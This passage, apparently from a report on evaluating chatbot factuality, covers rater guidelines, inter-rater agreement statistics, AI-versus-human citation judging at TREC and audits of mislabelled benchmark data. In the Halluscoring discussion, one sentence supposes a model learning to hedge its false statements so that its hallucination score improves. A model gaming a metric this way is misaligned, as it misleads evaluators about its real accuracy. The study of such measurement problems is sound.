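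Part of this gain probably came from making the task easier, since raters who ignore small errors have less to disagree about. But those errors then go unrecorded. Google's guidelines for Bard took a similar approach when they treated the date of *Moonwalker* as minor. This approach would be wrong for a groundedness test in which one altered detail should fail a sentence.

*PRISM* (2026) reports a gain in rater agreement on a task closer to groundedness. The researchers tried to reconstruct a model's instructions from its internal activity, and raters marked anything in the reconstruction that the real instructions didn't support. Agreement was only moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.532, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then rewrote the scoring rules to separate unsupported additions from acceptable paraphrases and small differences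 in wording, and kappa rose to 0.746. The new rules may not explain the whole rise, because the second round used different items, which may have been easier, and the raters had practised by then.

An AI rater had similar trouble. Its agreement with the settled human labels rose from 0.441 to 0.705 after the researchers told it more clearly which additions to penalise. They tested both versions of the instructions against the same labels, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring the instructions to those items.

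These are before-and-after comparisons, not randomised experiments, and clearer rules don't always make people agree more. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), two people split three German administrative documents into single facts. Their agreement still varied widely after several rewrites of detailed guidelines, and they differed most on how finely to split the text. Three documents are a small sample, but the plastic bag example showed the same difficulty.

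Raters still disagree on some items when they have written examples of borderline cases. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a protocol with examples that show the difference between being supported by a reference text and being factually correct. Two people who used it independently agreed on 271 of 300 items. This is good agreement, but we can't tell how much the examples helped without a trial of the same task that leaves them out.

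When a rule is precise, raters can also agree closely even if the rule itself is debatable. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counts a made-up claim stated as fact as a hallucination, but counts a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty only as an error. Two people applied this rule to answers from 17 models, with kappas between 0.94 and 0.98. Another team could count both kinds of answer as hallucinations and agree just as closely. A model that learned to hedge its false statements would improve its hallucination score under the first rule but not the second.

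### Why companies change the rules, and how to do it safely

A company has to update its guidelines as its products change and new failures come to light, or its raters will consistently judge the wrong things. For example, guidelines written for a chatbot without links don't cover how to judge a citation. GopherCite's Red Bull answer is an example of a failure that came to light later. Project Lily's raters look for flattery, a known problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame for suicides. Researchers also can't complete the rules before collecting any ratings, because they need trial ratings to discover what the rules have left out.

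It therefore makes sense to control changes rather than prevent them. The first requirement is to store the guideline version with every rating. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for a project on Chinese court decisions, calls for every label to be traceable to its version and for every major change to have a date and a stated scope. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), people who manage labels for self-driving cars ask for the same thing, and one wants to know which batch followed which rules. These recommendations come from other fields, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. Without version numbers, an engineer can't tell the 8,000 old labels in the earlier example from the 2,000 new ones.

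The next step is to relabel the old items that a change affects. *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of labelled medical texts on prion diseases, changed several rules during labelling. For example, it didn't label "brain" as a location in the body at first, but later did. The team resolved the differences and applied the final rules throughout. But they hadn't kept each annotator's original training labels as separate versions, so they couldn't report how the two annotators' labels had differed. Saving the old labels before correcting them would have avoided this.

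Some rule changes are much easier to apply to old data than others. If a company decides that sentences without links should fail, software can find them and change their labels. Reversing that rule is harder because "fail" covers both false sentences and true ones without links, so someone has to check the facts again to separate them. A company can avoid this by asking raters two questions, whether the sentence is true and whether a link supports it, and combining the answers later. If the rule changes, the company only has to combine the existing answers differently.

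When old scores must remain comparable with new ones, raters can judge the same sample of answers under both versions of the rules. In the earlier example, this would show that the new rule alone lowers the score by 20 points. Rating the sample twice takes extra work at each change, so it is better to introduce small changes together on a set date.

Worked examples help raters apply a new rule consistently. After a trial, *AraHalluEval* (2025), a test of Arabic models, added examples of what does not count as a hallucination. A grammatical error, for instance, counts only if it causes a misunderstanding. For citations, a useful example would be the Wikipedia article that gives two dates for the Marley museum, with the correct label and the reason for it.

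Calibration rounds test whether raters understand the rules. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which several people label the same documents, measure their agreement and revise the rules. Newcomers label a small set with known answers. If they do badly, the project retrains them or, preferably, improves the guidelines. It makes sense to suspect the rules first because newcomers can't rely on the unwritten habits that experienced raters have picked up.

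*Thomson* recommends that people label items independently before discussing them, and that later discussion focus on selected disagreements. The meetings that raters described to the Guardian show the risk of relying on discussion. Once the more forceful person wins, the record shows agreement, and the company loses the evidence that its rule can be read two ways. If the company keeps the original labels and has a third person record the reason for the final one, it can use the dispute as a worked example.

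An "unsure" option is useful for similar reasons. In the earlier example, if the raters who tossed a coin had marked "unsure" instead, every remaining choice would have been right. The option works best if raters can say why they are unsure, because an unclear rule, a conflicting source and a lack of expertise need different responses. It doesn't help with raters who are confidently wrong, and tired raters may use it to finish faster.

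### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who finds the work dull or the rules confusing can paste the task into a chatbot and submit its verdict. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and saw internal documents. One document indicated that the projects can involve more than 10,000 people. All three contractors said reviewers must not use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One said "tons" of people had been caught. Another admitted using AI when they needed "a little boost", and shared what they presented as a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work.

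Evidence of the practice comes from a contracting company as well as from anonymous accounts. Mercor, which supplies contractors to OpenAI, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes people when it confirms they have done so. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman had also told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI answers. The number of people who do this is unknown. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that 404 Media's report contains no detailed reply from OpenAI.

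Undisclosed AI use matters because having several raters reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people judge whether a claim is true, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If two of them secretly use the same chatbot, which gives both the same verdict and is also wrong 20% of the time, they always outvote the third, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time. The chatbot would have to be wrong about half as often as a person to make up for the lost independence.

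The usual quality check, which measures how often raters agree, would miss the problem. Three independent raters with a 20% error rate agree unanimously on 52% of claims. If all three rely on the same chatbot's verdicts, they agree on 100%, which looks to the company like a big improvement. The danger is greater if the chatbot is closely related to the model being rated, because it may have the same false information that led to the model's errors.

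Seeing an AI system's suggestion can sway people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers, some of whom saw labels suggested by a model. Those workers were no faster, but they were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be smaller when a rater can look up the answer, such as a date. But a rater who is short of time and unsure of the rules is in a similar position to one doing a subjective task.

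Companies can't easily stop raters from using AI. OpenAI's contractors who review other raters' work aren't allowed to use AI-detection software, which one of the documents calls unreliable. They look instead for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and they aren't allowed to tell raters what made them suspicious. These checks could miss people who use AI carefully and penalise honest raters who write tidily or work quickly. Research projects have tried blocking copy and paste or showing the task as an image, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites evidence that such measures reduce AI use without eliminating it.

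A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. That is probably true of one person choosing at random, because random choices favour no particular kind of answer and more ratings will dilute them. Mistakes from a widely used chatbot are harder to dilute, because every rater who consults it adds the same ones.

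## How far do raters agree with one another?

Two people who judge the same sentence under the same guidelines often reach different verdicts. Frequent disagreement means either that many labels are wrong or that the question has no single answer. What a model learns from such labels depends partly on who happened to rate each sentence. Raters can also agree because they share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

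### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose they label 100 sentences as supported or unsupported by their citations:

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: supported** | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| **Rater A: unsupported** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

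They agree on 88 sentences, so raw agreement is 88%. That sounds high, but each rater marks 90% of the sentences as supported. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "supported" for 81% of sentences (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsupported" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

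κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had marked half of the sentences as supported, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same raw agreement of 88% would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Kappa is low in the example because the raters seldom agree about which sentences are unsupported. At least one of them marks 16 sentences as unsupported, but they agree on only four. When one rater marks a sentence as unsupported, the other does too only 40% of the time. A company that uses ratings to catch unsupported sentences cares most about those 16, but the 84 easy sentences that both raters mark as supported account for most of the raw agreement. Someone who marked every sentence "supported" without reading it would agree with either rater 90% of the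 time, more often than the two raters agree with each other, but would have a kappa of 0.

The rarer errors are, the higher raw agreement can be between raters who never flag the same ones. If each of two raters marks two sentences in a hundred as unsupported, with no overlap, raw agreement is 96% but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is −0.02. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) notes that chance-corrected scores can turn negative in this way for rare categories.

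Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, equal to 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 0.34 for the 100 sentences. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha also works when there are more than two raters or when some have skipped items. On a numerical scale, it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

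Kappa and alpha can be low even when raters give similar scores. If nearly every item deserves the same score, small differences between raters are enough to bring alpha down to zero. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an alpha of −0.043 for two people who scored the coherence of written justifications, although 92% of their scores were within one point of each other.

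Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, whose correction for chance is less affected by rare labels. It can give a much higher figure than kappa. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) compared an AI rater's labels with human ones and found raw agreement of 86.7%, a kappa of 0.50 and an AC1 of 0.85. The 100 sentences above also have an AC1 of 0.85, but a kappa of 0.33. A team could report whichever figure looks best, so the most useful thing to publish is the full table of raters' choices.

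### Agreement about facts and citations

Raters can agree closely about single claims if they all check the same source. Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their FActScore data to two fact-checkers, who both consulted Wikipedia. The two agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT's claims, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for PerplexityAI's. If both used each label about as often as it appears in the full data, these rates correspond to kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. The claims came from biographies, where agreement is easier because a birth date or a film role leaves little room for interpretation. Agreement was lower in *FEVER* (2018), a data set that predates these chatbots. Five people checked each of 7,506 claims against Wikipedia, and their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two raters, was 0.68.

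Raters can agree less when they have more evidence to consider. For *VeriTrail* (2025), four freelancers checked 560 claims against nine or ten news articles each, and a researcher checked them against the full collection. Alpha was 0.49. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues had two members of their team label 300 claims using up to ten web results for each. For claims from biographies, the two also judged passages from the person's Wikipedia article, and they agreed more about those than about the web results. The sample was probably harder than an ordinary batch, because the researchers had balanced it to include equal numbers of claims that an automated checker had accepted and rejected.

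Rashkin and colleagues tested the "according to" standard by having five trained raters judge 200 outputs from each system. Pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 92% of the verdicts about support. The raters agreed less with two researchers, who had rated 50 examples from each of two tasks and settled on joint answers. The researchers were stricter. For example, raters accepted as understandable a summary that began "in fact, it's an advert from cosmetics giant Revlon", but the researchers rejected it, presumably because a reader can't tell what "it" is. Alpha for whether summaries were understandable was −0.04 between raters and researchers, against 0.46 among the raters. Raters who train together can pick up the same lenient habits, and measuring agreement within the group won't reveal them.

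Factuality seems harder to agree on than groundedness. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), pairs of medical experts reached an alpha of 0.76 on whether a passage supported a statement, but only 0.51 on whether a statement was factual. One likely reason is that clinicians bring different knowledge and experience to questions of fact. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers merged "partial support" with "support" before calculating the 0.76.

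Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two medical experts gave the same label to 69% of facts, after spending about six minutes on each. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), lay raters' agreement on verdicts about medical claims was low, with a kappa of 0.24, and the experts' kappa was 0.02 lower.

*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher figure, but it measured something different. Specialists in 32 fields wrote questions and then judged AI answers to their own questions. The researchers reviewed the specialists' labels for 60 engineering questions and 60 medical questions, and agreed with over 85% of them for most types of label. This probably overstates how often two independent experts would match, because someone who sees a label and finds it reasonable may accept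 it even if they would have chosen a different one.

| Study | What raters judged | Items | Raters per item | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Claims, against Wikipedia | A tenth of the data | 2 | 88–96% | – |
| *FEVER* | Claims, against Wikipedia | 7,506 | 5 | – | 0.68 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whole outputs, against a source | 200 per system | 5 | 88–92% | 0.69–0.79 |
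| *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* | Support from a passage | 1,280 | 2 | – | 0.76 |
| | Factuality | 972 | 2 | – | 0.51 |
| Amatya and colleagues | Claims, against Wikipedia | 173 | 2 | 82% | 0.64 |
| | Claims, against web results | 261 | 2 | 78% | 0.50 |
| *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | Health facts | 129 | 2 | 69% | 0.52 |
| *VeriTrail* | Claims, against news articles | 560 | 5 | – | 0.49 |

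Researchers often call a value around 0.5 "moderate" and one around 0.75 "substantial". These labels are conventions, and a company can't use them to work out how many errors its raters will miss.

### Whole answers and preferences

Raters can agree more or less often on whole answers than on single claims, depending on what they are asked. If two raters have an independent 95% chance of agreeing about each claim, they will agree about all ten claims in an answer only about 60% of the time. But if they only have to pass or fail the answer, they may both fail it for different reasons and count as agreeing. Length also makes the task harder. Among Rashkin and colleagues' tasks, alpha on support was lowest for news summaries, at 0.69. The summaries also took the longest to rate, about four and a half minutes each even after practice, compared with just over one minute for a conversational answer.

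Raters agree less about which answer they prefer than they do on most of the factual tasks. InstructGPT's raters picked the same answer about 73% of the time. With two options and no ties, chance agreement is about 50%, so this would be a kappa of about 0.45.

How often raters prefer the same answer is a poor guide to how often they agree about facts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined comparisons on which raters had split and found that many of the splits came down to format, personal taste, or how an answer should refuse a request. Two raters can agree about every fact in two answers and still prefer different ones because one of them likes bullet points. They can also prefer the same answer without either having checked its facts.

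### People against GPT-4o at TREC

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges' ratings with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on nearly 11,000 citations. The citations came from answers in 45 submissions to the 2024 TREC evaluation, covering 36 topics that the organisers had drawn from Bing searches. For each sentence in an answer, both a NIST-trained judge and GPT-4o read the first passage cited and rated its support for the sentence as full, partial or none.

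The judges worked on 22 of the topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels. On the other 14, they could see its label but made their own decisions.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Both chose full support | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| Both chose partial support | 11.9% | 18.7% |
| Both chose no support | 13.7% | 15.9% |
| **Same label** | **56%** | **72%** |
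| Kappa, worked out from the published totals | 0.33 | 0.57 |

When judges worked from scratch, about 83% of the mismatches between the person and the model involved the middle label, "partial support". The most common mismatch, 15.1% of all judgements, was a sentence that the model labelled partly supported and the person labelled unsupported. In only 7.4% of judgements did one choose full support and the other no support. Dropping the middle label would help less than these figures suggest, because the person and the model would still have disagreed 26% of the time on whether a passage fully supports a sentence.

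The rise from 56% to 72% can't be attributed to the visible label alone, because the topics were different. It also doesn't show that the labels got better. A visible suggestion can sway people, so some of the matches may come from raters repeating the model's label.

The judges and GPT-4o often labeled individual sentences differently, but their scores ranked the 45 submissions in much the same order. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was above 0.79, which means that they agreed on which of two submissions was better about 90% of the time. The rankings can be this similar because mistakes on single sentences tend to cancel out over the hundred or more sentences from each submission. GPT-4o also gave higher scores than the judges overall, but this doesn't affect the order if it raises every submission's score equally.

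To find out who was right in the disputed cases, the researchers took a random sample of 537 and gave them to another person, who judged them from scratch. This independent judge sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first judge:

| The independent judge's label matched | First judge had worked from scratch | First judge had seen GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| The first judge | 31% | 37% |
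| Neither | 18% | 11% |

Some of the first judges' mistakes were careless. One answer called Swift's romance with Joe Jonas age-appropriate because both were 19. The judge chose "no support", although the cited passage made the same point in nearly the same words. Another judge chose "full support" for a sentence about Harry Styles that the passage didn't back up, perhaps from memory of the subject. GPT-4o made different errors. It treated police and security specialists as the same, missed the ends of sentences, and gave "partial support" to passages that were only similar in theme.

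This result is good evidence that human labels shouldn't automatically count as correct, but weaker evidence that the model is better. Only one person re-judged the pairs, and that person was lenient, choosing full support for half of them. The sample contained only disputed pairs, so it excluded any mistakes that the first judge and GPT-4o shared. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, but this may only reflect a shared tendency to choose "partial support", which each model did for about half of the disputed pairs.

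For the 2025 results, Upadhyay and colleagues compared scores from a newer AI rater, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, with those of NIST's assessors on 17 topics. They again found similar rankings, but don't say how often individual labels matched. The model gave a higher citation recall score than the assessors did to every submission that both had scored, but the size of the difference varied. One submission rose from 48% to 79% and from 17th place to sixth, so an AI rater can rank particular systems unfairly even when its overall ranking is close to the assessors'.

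Also in 2025, the organisers of the RAGTIME evaluation needed 25,032 citation labels and had GPT-5 Mini supply 7,961 of them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* acknowledges that someone still has to check how reliable the labels are.

### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a research survey, traces rater disagreement to the data, the task and the people. It separates random variation, which shrinks as more people rate an item, from systematic variation, which does not. In ratings of facts and citations, the main causes of disagreement are carelessness, missing evidence, ambiguous claims, unclear thresholds and real dispute.

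Carelessness is the most random of these causes of disagreement, though even careless mistakes can favour one label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately and then discussed the ones they disagreed about. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "no contradiction" to "contradiction". Raters evidently find it easier to overlook a contradiction than to imagine one, so tired raters will tend to pass bad answers more often than they fail good ones.

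Careful raters can disagree if they see different evidence. Amatya and colleagues had one automated checker verify the same biographical claims twice, once against web results and once against the person's Wikipedia article. For the untrained model's biographies, the checker reached the same verdict on only 73% of claims. Two people who made no mistakes might differ about as often if one searched the web and the other read only the Wikipedia article. In *VeriTrail*, 13% of the claims required articles that the freelancers didn't have.

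An ambiguous claim can be true on one reading and false on another. Chiang and Lee point out that the statement that Dick Hanley died in 1970 is true of the football figure and false of the swimmer, so two raters who have different men in mind will both be right. Sources can be ambiguous too. One answer in Rashkin and colleagues' data credits John Mayer with founding a charity, but the matching sentence in the source names the founder only as "mayer". Raters accepted this but the researchers didn't, and anyone who already knows about the singer is unlikely to notice the gap.

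Much of the disagreement over partial support arises because the label definitions don't specify how far a sentence may go beyond its source. For example, one answer about Taylor Swift stated that some partners had reportedly taken advantage of her naivety, but the passage described only her relationship with John Mayer. The human judge chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial support. Thakur and colleagues sided with the human judge, but a strict reader could reasonably object that a passage about one partner doesn't fully support a claim about "some partners".

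Finally, raters can disagree because the evidence conflicts. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) asked crowd workers which answer they believed when web pages disagreed, and why. Some chose the answer that most pages gave, while others relied on the most trustworthy source, the most recent page or their own common sense. These methods are all defensible but can lead to different answers. A rater who counts pages might date the Marley museum to 1987, while one who trusts a newspaper from the time would choose 1986.

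These causes are often hard to distinguish using the labels alone. *VeriTrail* re-examined its disputed claims and found a mixture of plain errors and reasonable differences in interpretation. Asking raters whether they are sure is a simple way to start separating the causes. Alpha was 0.68 for the 56% of claims on which nobody reported doubt, and 0.38 for the rest. AmbiFC, an earlier study that *VeriTrail* cites, found a similar gap, 0.55 against 0.21.

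### Should companies average disagreement away?

Projects usually take a majority vote and discard the individual labels, which works well when mistakes are random and independent. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, and says projects should remove it by correcting mistakes or improving the task. When a task draws on people's own beliefs and experiences, the paper argues for recording and studying their disagreement.

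The case for keeping a record of disagreement is that votes of three to two and five to nothing produce the same label, even though the first is far less certain. Rashkin and colleagues suggest separating unanimous cases from those that may be ambiguous, and *VeriTrail* suggests publishing the spread of labels alongside the verdict. Experts don't always agree either. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which concerns errors in medical text, the first group of raters mostly agreed when there was no error, while medical experts and fact-checkers were more likely to agree that there was one. But alpha was low within each of these two expert groups, so the researchers treat both groups' judgements as another view of the data, not as the final truth.

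Both sides have a point, because the right way to treat a disagreement depends on its cause. If two out of five raters think that the Marley museum opened in 1987, the sensible response is to look up the date. Their votes are evidence about the raters and the sources they found, and don't mean there is a 40% chance that the museum opened that year. But if raters split over whether "some partners" stretches the source too far, more research won't settle it, and a model trained on a single confident label will learn to be more certain than the raters were.

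Throwing out the disputed items is worse than either approach. It makes the remaining labels look more reliable, but it removes the hard cases that a chatbot will still have to handle. Storing every rater's label takes very little space and leaves the choice open. A company that stores only the majority label can't recover the individual votes later.

### Agreement after discussion

Many projects have raters discuss their disagreements until they agree. This can improve the labels, because one rater may point out a contradiction that the other missed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, the two experts agreed on nearly every text after discussion. But this higher agreement doesn't show that two other people, working separately, would reach the same labels.

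If the two raters of the 100 sentences discuss their 12 disputes and settle all of them, agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1. But suppose rater A is more forceful and wins every time, as raters described happening in meetings at Google's contractor. The final labels are then A's original labels, though they appear to reflect two opinions. The raters also have no reason to discuss the 88 sentences they already agree on, so any mistakes they share will remain.

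Having raters discuss their disagreements and then rate new items separately is a better test of whether they apply the rules the same way. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, the two experts agreed on 64% of facts in the first round, discussed the disputed ones, and agreed on 72% in the second. If the second round used new facts, as the combined figures suggest, the increase is evidence that the experts were applying the rules more similarly, though the new facts may also have been easier. To get both good labels and an accurate measure of agreement, a project can calculate kappa from the labels raters gave before discussion and use the discussed labels for everything else.

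## How often are raters right?

Close agreement between raters doesn't show how often they are right, because they can make the same mistake. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for mixed teams of people and AI systems, treats correct labels and shared bias as rival explanations for agreement. To tell which is true, a company needs some items whose correct answers it already knows.

### Hidden test items

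A company can mix items with known answers into a rater's ordinary work and count how many the rater gets right. The rater can't tell which items are tests, so the score should reflect normal effort. The test items have to be about as hard as the rest of the work, or the score will be too high or too low.

A single score hides the difference between passing false sentences and failing true ones. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's sentences are false, and a rater passes 30% of the false ones and fails 10% of the true ones. The rater then fails 16% of all sentences, and more than half of those are true. A company that took the labels at face value would think the chatbot was wrong 16% of the time. If hidden items have revealed both of the rater's error rates, the company can recover the right figure:

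share of false sentences = (share failed − *f*<sub>true</sub>) / (1 − *f*<sub>true</sub> − *f*<sub>false</sub>) = (0.16 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 0.10

Here *f*<sub>true</sub> is the share of true sentences the rater fails, and *f*<sub>false</sub> is the share of false sentences the rater passes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) applies the same correction to one person's checks of image labels. On test images with known answers, this person never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones, so a raw count of wrong labels would have been too low.

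The correction needs many test items. A rater who gets 16 out of 20 right scores 80%, but their true accuracy could easily be from about 58% to 92%.

### Specialists tested in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used hidden items to test how well specialists check long research reports that AI systems write after searching the literature. The researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as public health, control theory and environmental engineering. Each student wrote six research questions on topics where they had published as first author. AI systems answered with reports, and the student chose the three they felt most confident checking. The researchers picked about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong.

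About a quarter of the items were hidden test claims, with four unsupported claims for every supported one. The students knew that some items were tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay.

The researchers made each unsupported claim by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. One altered sentence swapped two papers on antibiotic resistance, so that each got credit for the other's finding. Another changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300. A third called persistence the main factor behind language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence called it one of several. Planting errors takes little work, because the researchers only have to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. For the supported claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, had a model compare each one with its source, and then checked it themselves.

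Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. When the researchers later revealed these claims and explained how they had made them, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers, so doubtful answers don't explain their errors.

The specialists' 60.8% accuracy is hard to interpret because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set contained planted errors. Someone who marked every claim "unsupported" without reading it would have scored 84%. The totals imply that the specialists missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how they did on the 23 supported claims.

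The finding also doesn't show how often raters misjudge ordinary claims, because the researchers designed the errors to be subtle. A rater can catch a swapped citation, for example, only by looking up the papers. Chatbots do make mistakes like these, and the researchers based the planted errors on a list of failures seen in real reports, but chatbots also make mistakes that are much easier to spot. The finding is still a serious warning about expert labels, because these raters knew their subjects, had chosen their reports and had a financial reason to be careful.

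### Judging disputes instead of labelling from scratch

Huang and colleagues then had the same specialists review their labels with help from AI systems, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An AI system checks every claim and gives a verdict with reasons.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence as a challenge.
3. A specialist compares the two sets of reasons, and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
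4. The researchers score the AI system against the revised labels.

They repeated this with stronger AI systems, including their own checker, DeepFact-Eval:

| Round | What the specialists did | Correct labels on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labelled claims alone | 60.8% |
| 1 | Judged challenges from SmolAgents, running on GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Judged challenges from DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
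| 3 | Judged challenges from DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the first round of challenges, the specialists usually switched their answer when the AI system was right and kept it when the AI system was wrong. They had been wrong and the AI system right on 40 hidden claims, and they switched to the right answer on 32. They had been right and the AI system wrong on another 23, and they kept their answer on 19. The revised labels were more accurate than the specialists or the AI system (73%) had been alone.

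The specialist and the AI system agreed on the remaining claims. Both were wrong on 16 of these, and the specialists corrected none of the errors, because the procedure is designed to trigger a second look only when the two disagree. Errors that people share with every challenger will stay in the data.

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because several things changed at once. As auditors, the experts compared two arguments, which is easier than searching the literature for evidence. They also returned to the same claims up to three times, and the AI systems got better from round to round. A comparison group that rechecked its own labels without AI help would have shown how much of the 30-point gain came from rechecking alone.

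The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time. On the test claims, about two-thirds of the effort went into the first, unaided round, and the later rounds combined took the rest.

### Rechecking older labels

Researchers can also measure raters' accuracy by rechecking human labels in published data. In an early example, *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared about 16,000 labels that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore with the verdicts of SAFE, an automated checker that searches Google. The two matched 72% of the time. The researchers then investigated 100 of the disputed claims and judged SAFE correct on 76.

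If that sample is typical, about a fifth of the human labels were wrong (28% × 76%). But the human fact-checkers had been told to use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. Some of the labels counted as wrong may have been correct judged by Wikipedia alone.

Later audits have used the same approach. An AI system flags labels that it disagrees with, and people decide who was right:

| Audit | Labels compared | Labels reviewed | Result |
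|---|---|---|---|
| *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* | 640, from four data sets | All that the models disputed | 6% to 21% of labels wrong, depending on the data set |
| Seo and colleagues | 1,749, from 14 data sets | 344 | 6.7% of labels wrong and 9.1% ambiguous |
| Huang and colleagues: scientific claims (SciFact) | 188 | 29 | In 12 cases, the data set's own evidence didn't support its label |
| Huang and colleagues: expert questions (ExpertQA) | 200 | 30 of the 90 disputed | Reviewers sided with the AI system on 28 |
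| Huang and colleagues: chatbot answers (Factcheck-Bench) | 200 | 36 | 32 labels probably wrong or debatable |

The error percentages for whole data sets are probably too low, since nobody rechecked the labels that the AI systems accepted. The results for disputed labels may be too favourable to the AI system, because Huang and colleagues built the checker that disputed the labels and judged the Factcheck-Bench cases themselves. The ExpertQA result is more convincing because outside specialists reviewed those claims without seeing either verdict. It also shows that agreement between raters is weak evidence that their labels are right, since ExpertQA reports that its researchers agreed with most of the original specialists' labels they reviewed.

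Some of the wrong labels are oversights. In one data set, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, yet the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with it. Other labels claim more than the evidence supports. In SciFact, the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer is labeled true. The study behind that label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a rare mutation was more frequent among the patients.

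Other labels are hard to call right or wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a news summary that raters can verify only if they know that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean Manchester United. They found more ambiguous labels than wrong ones, so a data set's error rate depends partly on how auditors treat ambiguous labels.

Raters also miss errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that reviewers working on a data set called DeFacto had recorded 1,627 factual errors. The total rose to 2,131 after they considered further errors suggested by a model, so the earlier labels had missed at least 24%.

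Wrong labels can change which AI system appears to be best. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and moved a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3, from second place to eighth out of nine. When Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items, a specialised checker, MiniCheck, dropped from second to fifth.

### Why a majority vote helps less than expected

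The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take a vote. Suppose five raters each have a 75% chance of being right about every item, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10(0.75)<sup>3</sup>(0.25)<sup>2</sup> + 5(0.75)<sup>4</sup>(0.25) + (0.75)<sup>5</sup> = 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 ≈ 0.90

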